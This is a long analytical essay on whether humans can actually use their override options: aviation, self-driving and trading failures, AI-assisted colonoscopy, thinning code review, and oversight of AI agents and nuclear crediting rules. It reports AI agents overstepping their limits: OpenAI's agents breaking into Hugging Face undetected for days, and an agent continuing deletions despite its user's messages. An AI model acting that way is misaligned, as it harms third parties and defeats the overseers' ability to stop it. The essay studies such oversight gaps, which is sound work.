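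Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing tested MCAS. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) explains that the original MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees and that Boeing later raised this to 2.5. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or repeated activations. Boeing told the NTSB that its pilots had assessed an activation to the maximum and that it had reassessed the hazard after the change.

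Ignorance of the procedure is a weaker explanation for the Ethiopian crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revision to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to move the switches to cut-out and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and evidently used them soon after the second nose-down movement, but by then the tail was badly out of position. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines also stayed at take-off thrust, and that the crew found the nose-down force increasingly hard, and eventually impossible, to oppose.

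The cut-out switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim, which was the quickest way to undo what MCAS had already done. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which were possible only if someone had switched the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had the same number of options throughout the flight, but the switches would have been far more useful before the first nose-down movement than after the second. The decisive problem for this crew was time, as they had much less than the full six-minute flight in which to act.

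Design error explains both crashes at least as well as any lack of control by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and on Lion Air 610 that sensor was a replacement that a repairer had miscalibrated. The Indonesian committee (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019) called for a fail-safe design and a redundant system, according to the Anchorage Daily News, and also blamed the airline's maintenance and the pilots. If a second sensor could have stopped MCAS from acting on the first one's false reading, neither crew would have needed the cut-out.

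The design error and the pilots' difficulty both came from the engineers' assumption that pilots who had a way to counteract MCAS would be able to use it. The severity rating relied on that assumption and allowed Boeing to build MCAS with little protection. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, which led to later changes in certification guidance.

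### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's automated driving group was testing the car with one employee in the driver's seat. The employee could take control at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing a red knob. Under company procedure, she was supposed to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

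The NTSB combined the car's data with video of the operator to reconstruct the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The software | What an attentive operator could do | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Perhaps nothing yet, as the car was still on a curve | Looking down at her phone |
| 3.9 | Predicted that she would stay in the next lane | See the pedestrian and brake to a stop | Looking down |
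| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second pause, without an alert | Brake hard and reduce the impact | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Almost nothing | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Nothing | Steered left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Its software had reclassified her several times, switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

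Uber had added the one-second pause, called action suppression, to keep the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check and the operator time to step in, but the car did not alert her when it began. It used up most of the remaining time budget, but it was not a case of override latency, because her brake pedal would have worked at once.

About nineteen minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later, about as fast as people in the experiments. She knew how to take over, but the alert before the crash came only a fifth of a second before impact. Even an alert at the start of the pause, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have been too late if she again needed three seconds.

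The plan therefore depended on an operator who was already watching. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She was not following the driving closely enough to respond in the time available.

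The operator's own misconduct could also explain the crash, and the NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it called long distraction a typical effect of automation that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car. A different operator might have watched the road that night, but Uber had little way of knowing which operators did, because supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cameras facing them.

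The design explains the death at least as well. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. This fits Bainbridge's rule that failures lasting a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on, removed the pause and put a second employee back in the car.

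### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2012, had more time than any of these operators and was dealing with its own software on its own computers. On 1 August 2012, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market went wrong. It had 212 customer orders to fill and sent out millions of smaller ones. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

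The fault began with an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On that server, the flag now started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

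The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the router and the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the first e-mail, staff had almost an hour and a half to act before any faulty order reached the market.

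After the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an internal account. The SEC faults Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which implies that staff could formally have disconnected the router. But the account held shares from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position had come from. The monitoring screen generated no alerts, did not display each account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

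Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. The technicians had a working command, but its effect depended on something they didn't know about the eighth server.

In the roughly 45 minutes before the orders stopped, Knight made 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. If the position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed that limit in less than a second. No person could have stopped the trading at the limit, but a late stop was still worth making, as in Yue's inbox,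 because stopping after five minutes would have avoided most of the loss.

The opaque state was the decisive gap in the failed repair, but it does not fully explain why trading continued, because staff did not need to know the cause to disconnect the router. They apparently tried to finish the diagnosis first, and the firm had no rule to the contrary. None of the four gaps quite covers this. An operator can have the time, skill and information to stop a machine and still hesitate, because stopping is disruptive and nobody has said when it is justified. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted Knight's service to its customers, though the SEC does not say whether this influenced anyone.

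The lack of an automatic limit explains the loss equally well. Knight already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, which shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a disaster drill after the market opened and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send orders by mistake.

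### What accident reports leave out

These investigations all followed serious failures. When an operator notices a fault, uses the right switch and carries on, someone rarely writes a report. A collection of accident reports will therefore contain many cases of unused options, however reliably operators use them the rest of the time.

Suppose 1,000 crews face the same emergency, and all those who don't use the cut-out crash, while the others don't. If 990 crews use it, investigators write ten reports. If only 500 do, they write 500. In both cases, every report describes a crew who did not use the cut-out, so a reader who doesn't know the total number of emergencies cannot tell a 99 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one.

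The Lion Air flight on the day before the crash is an unusual case of a successful intervention that investigators examined closely, and they did so only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If mechanics had fixed the sensor overnight, the flight would probably have left little more than an entry in a maintenance log. The three flights do not imply a success rate of one in three, since two are in the sample because they crashed and the third because of its connection with a crash.

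A few clear exceptions are still enough to show that a designer can't rely on Boeing's assumption about how trained pilots respond. Selection could explain why the crews who crashed were slow, but the crew who landed safely also took more than three and a half minutes. The NTSB noted that pilots' responses on all three flights did not match the assumptions.

Experiments can supply some of the successes that accident reports leave out, because the researchers choose the emergency and record every outcome. Almost all of Casner's pilots came close to a stall when their speed readings failed, but most then lowered the nose. The error that began the Air France accident is therefore probably common among experienced pilots, while failing to recover is probably much rarer, a difference that an accident report alone could not show.

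Hindsight also makes an unused option look easier to use than it was. Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the cut-out switch as the option that mattered. The crew had to find it among everything else they might have tried, while several alarms were sounding.

An investigation's purpose affects whether missing skill, bad design or a machine state that was hard to read seems to have mattered most. The SEC was enforcing a rule about brokers' controls, so its order focuses on missing controls, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The NTSB's 2019 report covers aircraft certification, and the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report also relied on preliminary accounts of the two crashes. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*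 came out in 2022.

Accident reports also cannot show whether automation does more good than harm overall, because nobody investigates the flights on which an autopilot kept tired pilots out of trouble. The NTSB's report on the Tempe death does give some background figures. In the year and a half before it, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car.

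Those figures do not include the occasions when an operator prevented a crash. Uber's operators told investigators that they sometimes met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that either the operator or the car had avoided them. After an operator took over, a tablet in the car displayed two buttons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for other cases. Each press recorded an intervention that had not ended in a crash.

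## Records from clinics, software teams and users of AI agents

Clinics and software companies also keep records of the occasions when nothing went wrong. A clinic logs every examination, whether or not the doctor found anything, and a code repository logs every change and who approved it. These records avoid the selection problem of accident reports, but studies that use them usually compare people before and after a new system arrived, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain a difference.

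### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

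Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use such a system perform when it is off. Four Polish clinics introduced one in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and the equipment turned it on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

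Before they started using the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In examinations without it after that, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. If the earlier rate had held, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The doctors' formal options were the same as before, because they could still look wherever they had looked earlier.

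On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, about 3 points better than on days without it in the same months. It was about 3 points worse than before the clinics had AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate how much these systems help, because the doctors in the comparison group may already have been doing worse unaided.

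### Other explanations for the fall

The clinics also became much busier, doing 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left room for more patients from the waiting list. Hurried doctors may miss more, and patients from the waiting list may have differed from earlier ones. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths, so they could not check whether doctors had hurried.

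The fall was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate fell by 15.1 points for the five women doctors and by 2.9 points for the fourteen men, and the men's fall could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate drop.

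Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors had decades of experience and did almost half of their later examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who come to rely on the system become less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping. If that is right, the doctors were more like Endsley's participants, who lost track of what was happening after watching for a while, than like pilots who had forgotten how to navigate by beacon.

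Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, interpret the findings more favourably. They describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a job less when a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if clinics fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

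The critics do not show that the Polish doctors had reallocated their attention in this way, and even if the doctors had, their falling detection rate on days without AI is a reason for concern. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors say the study is meant to generate hypotheses, and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

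### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

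| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary effect would still matter to operators, who usually have to take over from automation during a period when they are still using it.

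The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range for the change includes odds of detection up to 24 per cent lower than at the start, which would mean a detection rate of about 23 per cent instead of 28.3. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline. Several of them also did few examinations in that phase.

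In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates held up or improved over three years. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that in its supplementary data, doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas than doctors using it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed, although the letter describes them as well matched.

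Results for trainees are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations than those who trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors. Together, the studies give modest support to the idea that AI makes doctors less attentive on days it is off, and little support so far to the idea that it permanently erodes their skill.

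### More code and thinner review

Software teams have an unusually complete record of how they supervise each other's work. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read, comment on, approve or reject. After approval, the programmer merges the changes, and anyone on the team can later revert them. Where a company requires approval, the reviewer is at the fifth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the changes can't be merged until a person agrees.

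He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

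AI may not account for the whole increase. Developers chose when to start using it, and the researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times. Other methods give a lower average effect of adopting AI, in one case about 1.14 times. Reviewers have to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it. The company had also grown, so its total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

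The table applies the researchers' percentages to every 100 pull requests that the company handled before the target. The totals are approximate.

| Pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 100 | 310 |
| With a review by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

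Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, and it became less thorough. People commented on more pull requests in total, but the share they commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. A reviewer who tried to read every line of twice as many pull requests would have had about three and a half times as much to read.

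Review also thinned for code that AI had not written. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others, received about 9 per cent more comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging. The reviewers apparently had too much to review, rather than being less careful with AI's work than with their colleagues'.

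Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found that code output had risen while human review comments per line of code had fallen, and that code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13 and 23 per cent had used it to write review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that a growing volume of pull requests pushes teams towards AI review. Most developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid, but this is self-reported.

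### What merge and revert rates can miss

He and colleagues found that reverts, which should have risen if reviewers were letting through bad code, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

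Several explanations could account for steady revert rates despite thinner review, and the data cannot distinguish between them. The automated reviewers may catch the defects that people used to catch. Human review may never have caught many defects, so losing some of it would not affect reverts. Or defects may be building up unnoticed, since a team reverts a change only after someone recognises that it caused a problem, and fewer people now read the code.

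A steady rate can also hide a growing amount of work. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, so the share of pull requests that were reverted fell even though there were more reverts to deal with. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and a team that merged everything without checking it would have a rate of 100%. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

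Reviewing code also teaches people how it works. Someone who has read a change is more likely to know where to look when it breaks, so a team that reads less may take longer to diagnose a failure, even if failures are no more frequent. He and colleagues did not measure repair times. Their revert figures show how often the team used one of its options, but not how well it would handle a serious fault in code that nobody had read.

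The researchers worked from the company's own records, including its labels for AI-written code, but the company took no part in the analysis or writing. The researchers consider the setting unusually favourable because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. Reviewers may face less pressure at companies where AI has raised output less.

### Approvals and interruptions

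Many AI agents that write code or use a computer ask for permission before certain actions. The user can approve or refuse each request, interrupt the agent, or let some or all actions be approved automatically. Logs can record these choices, but the share of requests that users approve is weak evidence of human control unless we also know how many they should have refused.

Suppose an agent asks permission 1,000 times and 20 of the requests would do harm. A perfect supervisor refuses those 20 and approves 98 per cent, but so does a careless one who refuses 20 harmless requests and approves every harmful one. A user who clicks "yes" each time approves 100 per cent, only two points more than the perfect supervisor. This difference shrinks as agents become more reliable, so approval rates are least informative for the agents that people are most likely to leave alone.

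An approval rate does set a limit on how many harmful requests the user could have stopped. If the same user refused only 5 requests in 1,000, at least 15 of the 20 harmful ones got through. To calculate this, a developer must know from another source how many requests were harmful. One way is to plant some. Chan and colleagues, whose proposals Bodkin and colleagues review, suggest that companies direct an AI to try to subvert the research process and see whether their oversight systems catch it. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated oversight and does little to show whether the people involved understand what is going on.

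Automatic approval moves an agent from the fifth to the seventh level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so an action that used to need the user's approval now goes ahead unless the user interrupts in time. A user who turns it on after seeing hundreds of safe requests may be sensibly choosing where to focus their attention, or may be tired of the prompts. The log shows the same setting in both cases.

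Interruption rates are just as ambiguous. A user may interrupt less because the agent has improved or because they have stopped watching. An interruption shows that the user noticed something and acted, but not whether the command arrived in time. Yue's messages to OpenClaw would have looked like interruptions in a log, but the deletions continued.

The AI companies have published some figures of this kind about their own staff. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so people were doing more than watching. But the figure leaves out tasks that failed because nobody stepped in, whereas a collection of accident reports leaves out the successes.

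Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, and worked at a level at least equivalent to collaborating on more than 90 per cent. Under the definition that Bodkin and colleagues quote, an AI that leads completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and neither set measures whether the person who approved the work understood it. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest substitute, but note that someone can intervene repeatedly because the output looks wrong, without understanding the code.

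### When to bring the user back in

An agent could instead ask for confirmation only at certain points. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), researchers first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, processed documents or played a video game. When something went wrong, they usually reviewed the steps from the start, corrected the error and had the agent redo everything after it. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to check.

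Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. They tested it with 48 people, each of whom used both the checkpoints and a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with the checkpoints, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The users had the same power to correct the agent's mistakes in both versions, so the gain came from telling them when to use it.

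But the schedule that minimises time has fewer checks as agents improve. Suppose a task has 20 one-minute steps, a check takes one minute, and the agent makes at most one mistake, equally likely at any step. With a single check at the end, the agent has to redo an average of 10.5 minutes of work after a mistake. With a check after every fifth step, it redoes an average of 3. The three extra checks take 3 minutes and save 7.5 when there is a mistake, so they save time overall only if the agent makes a mistake in more than 40 per cent of tasks.

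For an agent that errs in one task in ten, checking only at the end is fastest in this example. That may be fine for filling in a spreadsheet, where the user can redo the work, but it would be a poor rule for emptying an inbox, where a mistake at the third step is permanent by the twentieth. A schedule of checks for such tasks would have to weigh the harm an action can do as well as the time it takes to repeat.

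### Evidence and argument about overseeing agents

Much of the 2026 literature on human oversight of agents is argument based on older evidence. Mitchell and colleagues say that people who oversee agents approve so many requests that they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue, and gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. In one study they cite, by Dhanorkar and colleagues, experienced developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

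Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so approvals from tired or inattentive users could teach an agent that careless work is acceptable. Their position paper does not test this effect. Their claim about attention is better supported than their claim about lasting loss of skill, given the Norwegian result and the mixed results from trials of AI help with learning. Their proposed remedies include deliberate pauses in the agent's work, training staff to recognise fatigue, and rotating people through oversight jobs.

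*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person can intervene only if they understand the situation well enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough causal influence to carry it out. Exercisable control has similar requirements. The paper warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. It judges oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which approval counts do not measure. The framework is based on discussions among researchers from several fields and provides definitions and a template rather than new measurements.

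Bodkin and colleagues have new data, but their main proposal goes beyond it. They want independent auditors to choose pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody on the team can, work on that piece would stop until somebody does. Their counts of review comments show that people are writing less about each line of code. They infer that people also understand less of it, though someone may read carefully and have nothing to say. They support this inference with remarks from people inside the companies, such as Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These first-hand reports are useful, but they do not show how common the habit is.

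### Nine days in July 2026

All these records depend on somebody knowing which machine to watch. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

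OpenAI was running the agents, so it could presumably have shut them down at any time during the attack. But it did not discover that they were the attackers until nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. In the inequality, *R* was therefore at least nine days, while the time budget for stopping the attack before it finished was at most three. A faster shutdown command would have made no difference, because OpenAI did not yet know that it needed to use one. The discovery date comes from OpenAI itself.

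## Engineering rules that credit only actions people can perform

In a US nuclear plant, a shutdown command like OpenAI's would not count as a safeguard until the owner had shown that staff could recognise the emergency and use the command in time. Once the regulator accepts an action as a safeguard, which safety engineers call *crediting* it, the owner can rely on people for a job that automatic equipment would otherwise have to do. Makers of cars and aircraft also face rules on whether people can do what is expected of them, and makers of some AI systems soon will, but these rules differ greatly in how much proof they require.

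### Time available and time required

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most explicit test. In its guidance for reviewers, the NRC (2016) requires that the time available for a manual action exceed the time operators need, and that operators can perform the action correctly and reliably within the time available. Engineers work out the time available from how the plant would behave in the emergency, and the time required by breaking the job into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump. The time available roughly corresponds to *B* in the inequality *R* + *L* ≤ *B*, and the time required to *R*.

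The NRC's earlier guidance on fires, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available. It is reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. The time required runs until the operator has checked that the action worked, so it includes the override latency, *L*.

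In a worked example from the guidance, a fire threatens one of a plant's two cooling-water systems, and two operators must leave the control room to protect the other by hand. The times in the example come from an imagined rehearsal.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Staff detect and locate the fire | 5 |
| The two operators reach the control room and get their instructions | 3 |
| They walk to their posts and call in by radio | 4 |
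| The control room switches to the second cooling system | 1 |
| The first operator pulls three breakers | 3 |
| The second operator closes a valve by hand | 4 |
| The first operator walks to another room and opens a pump's breaker | 3 |
| The control room checks the result | 1 |
| Total | 24 |

Half of the time passes before anyone touches a control. A rehearsal also leaves out the conditions of a real fire, such as water on the floor, faulty radios, smoke and fear. The NRC asked six experts how much longer the job would take with such delays. Their estimates ranged from about 1.25 to 2 times the rehearsed time and averaged about 1.5. In a harder version, where three valves had already closed by themselves, the rehearsed time of 32 minutes grew to between 43 and 60.

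The panel recommended that the time available be at least twice the time operators take in rehearsal. If the cooling system would fail after 40 minutes, operators who took 24 minutes in rehearsal would have 16 minutes to spare, but the recommendation would require 48 minutes in total. The NRC had wanted the figure for a regulation that it later abandoned. Its guidance presents the doubling as an illustration and leaves each plant to justify its own margin.

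The nuclear industry also has a standard for such actions, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), which gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times. According to GlobalSpec, an earlier edition set minimum intervals that a plant's design had to provide before its owner could credit an operator's action. The NRC accepted the 1994 edition's way of dividing up a task but warned that its time intervals came from tests on analogue controls and might not be accurate for newer ones.

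### What the demonstration has to include

Several of the NRC's conditions cover the other reasons operators may be unable to use an option they have. Under the 2016 guidance, operators may use only alarms, displays and equipment that would still work in the emergency. The analysis must assume the smallest crew the plant's licence allows, and written procedures must direct the action. For as long as the plant relies on the action, the owner must monitor whether operators keep the skill to perform it.

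The fire guidance generally allows no credit for using equipment the fire could reach, or for work by someone who would be fighting the fire at the time. The crew that demonstrates an action must be an established crew picked at random. The expert panel warned against choosing the most recently trained crew and letting it prepare.

For the final test in the 2016 guidance, the owner times every crew on a simulator that reproduces the plant. Each crew's time, plus a margin, must be less than the time available. The margin can be the longest time a crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. One slow crew is enough to fail the test, so it avoids the error of setting a car's warning time by the average driver. NRC staff look more closely if the time available exceeds the time required by less than about 30 minutes. If crews cannot pass, the NRC tells the owner to consider automating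 the action, as Bainbridge advised for failures too fast for people to handle.

A plant has few crews to test. If all six of six crews succeed, the true success rate could still be only about 61 per cent, because at that rate all six would pass about one time in twenty. The NRC therefore relies on the margin to cover the uncertainty left by such a small sample.

Britain relies less on operators in the early minutes. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) start by assuming that safety systems should work unaided for the first 30 minutes, and ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* covers how to judge a plant that departs from that assumption. A fixed period is simpler to check than a demonstration, but it excludes some quick actions that trained crews could perform.

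These tests take a lot of work. One plant's fire evaluation under the NRC guidance, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, runs to 98 pages, with photographs of the equipment, sketches of the fire areas and estimates of how quickly smoke detectors would respond. An owner can do this for a short list of actions in foreseen emergencies, but nobody could do it for every instruction a user might give an AI agent. The method also gives no credit to improvisation, such as the display that anaesthetists rebuilt before each operation, because no procedure covers it.

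### Grading a fault by how many drivers could cope

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for cars, engineers estimate what share of the public could cope with a fault, because car makers have no small group of licensed operators to test. The second edition dates from 2018. Engineers imagine a fault, such as steering that pulls to one side, and grade it in three ways. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability is whether the driver or someone else on the road could avoid the harm. Together, the grades determine how rigorously the maker must design and test the system, from level A to level D, the strictest. The table uses the example of a fault that could kill people in everyday driving.

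| Class | Share who can usually avoid harm | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Under 90% | D |
| C2 | 90% or more | C |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C0 | Controllable in general | None |

This grading would have distinguished the two takeover warnings in the earlier example, which had nearly the same average time. With the first warning, about 2 drivers in 1,000 responded too late, so it would be in class C1 if everyone who responded in time avoided harm. With the second, about 43 in 1,000 responded too late, which would put it in C2 and raise the required level.

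Notes in the standard describe a test for class C2 with 20 drivers. If all 20 cope, the maker can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least about 85 per cent of drivers would. The standard accepts this as adequate evidence, although the threshold for C2 is 90 per cent. Showing 99 per cent, the threshold for C1, with the same confidence would take 299 drivers without a failure, and according to the standard such a test may not be practical. Engineers can therefore justify C1 by argument, even though a C1 rating requires less work of them than C2 or C3.

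Boeing's severity rating for MCAS had the same weakness. ISO 26262 also assumes a driver who is trained, alert and obeying the law. But the safety driver in Tempe was not watching the road, and a driver may be watching a film while the car is legally doing the driving.

### Ten seconds for a driver who was not driving

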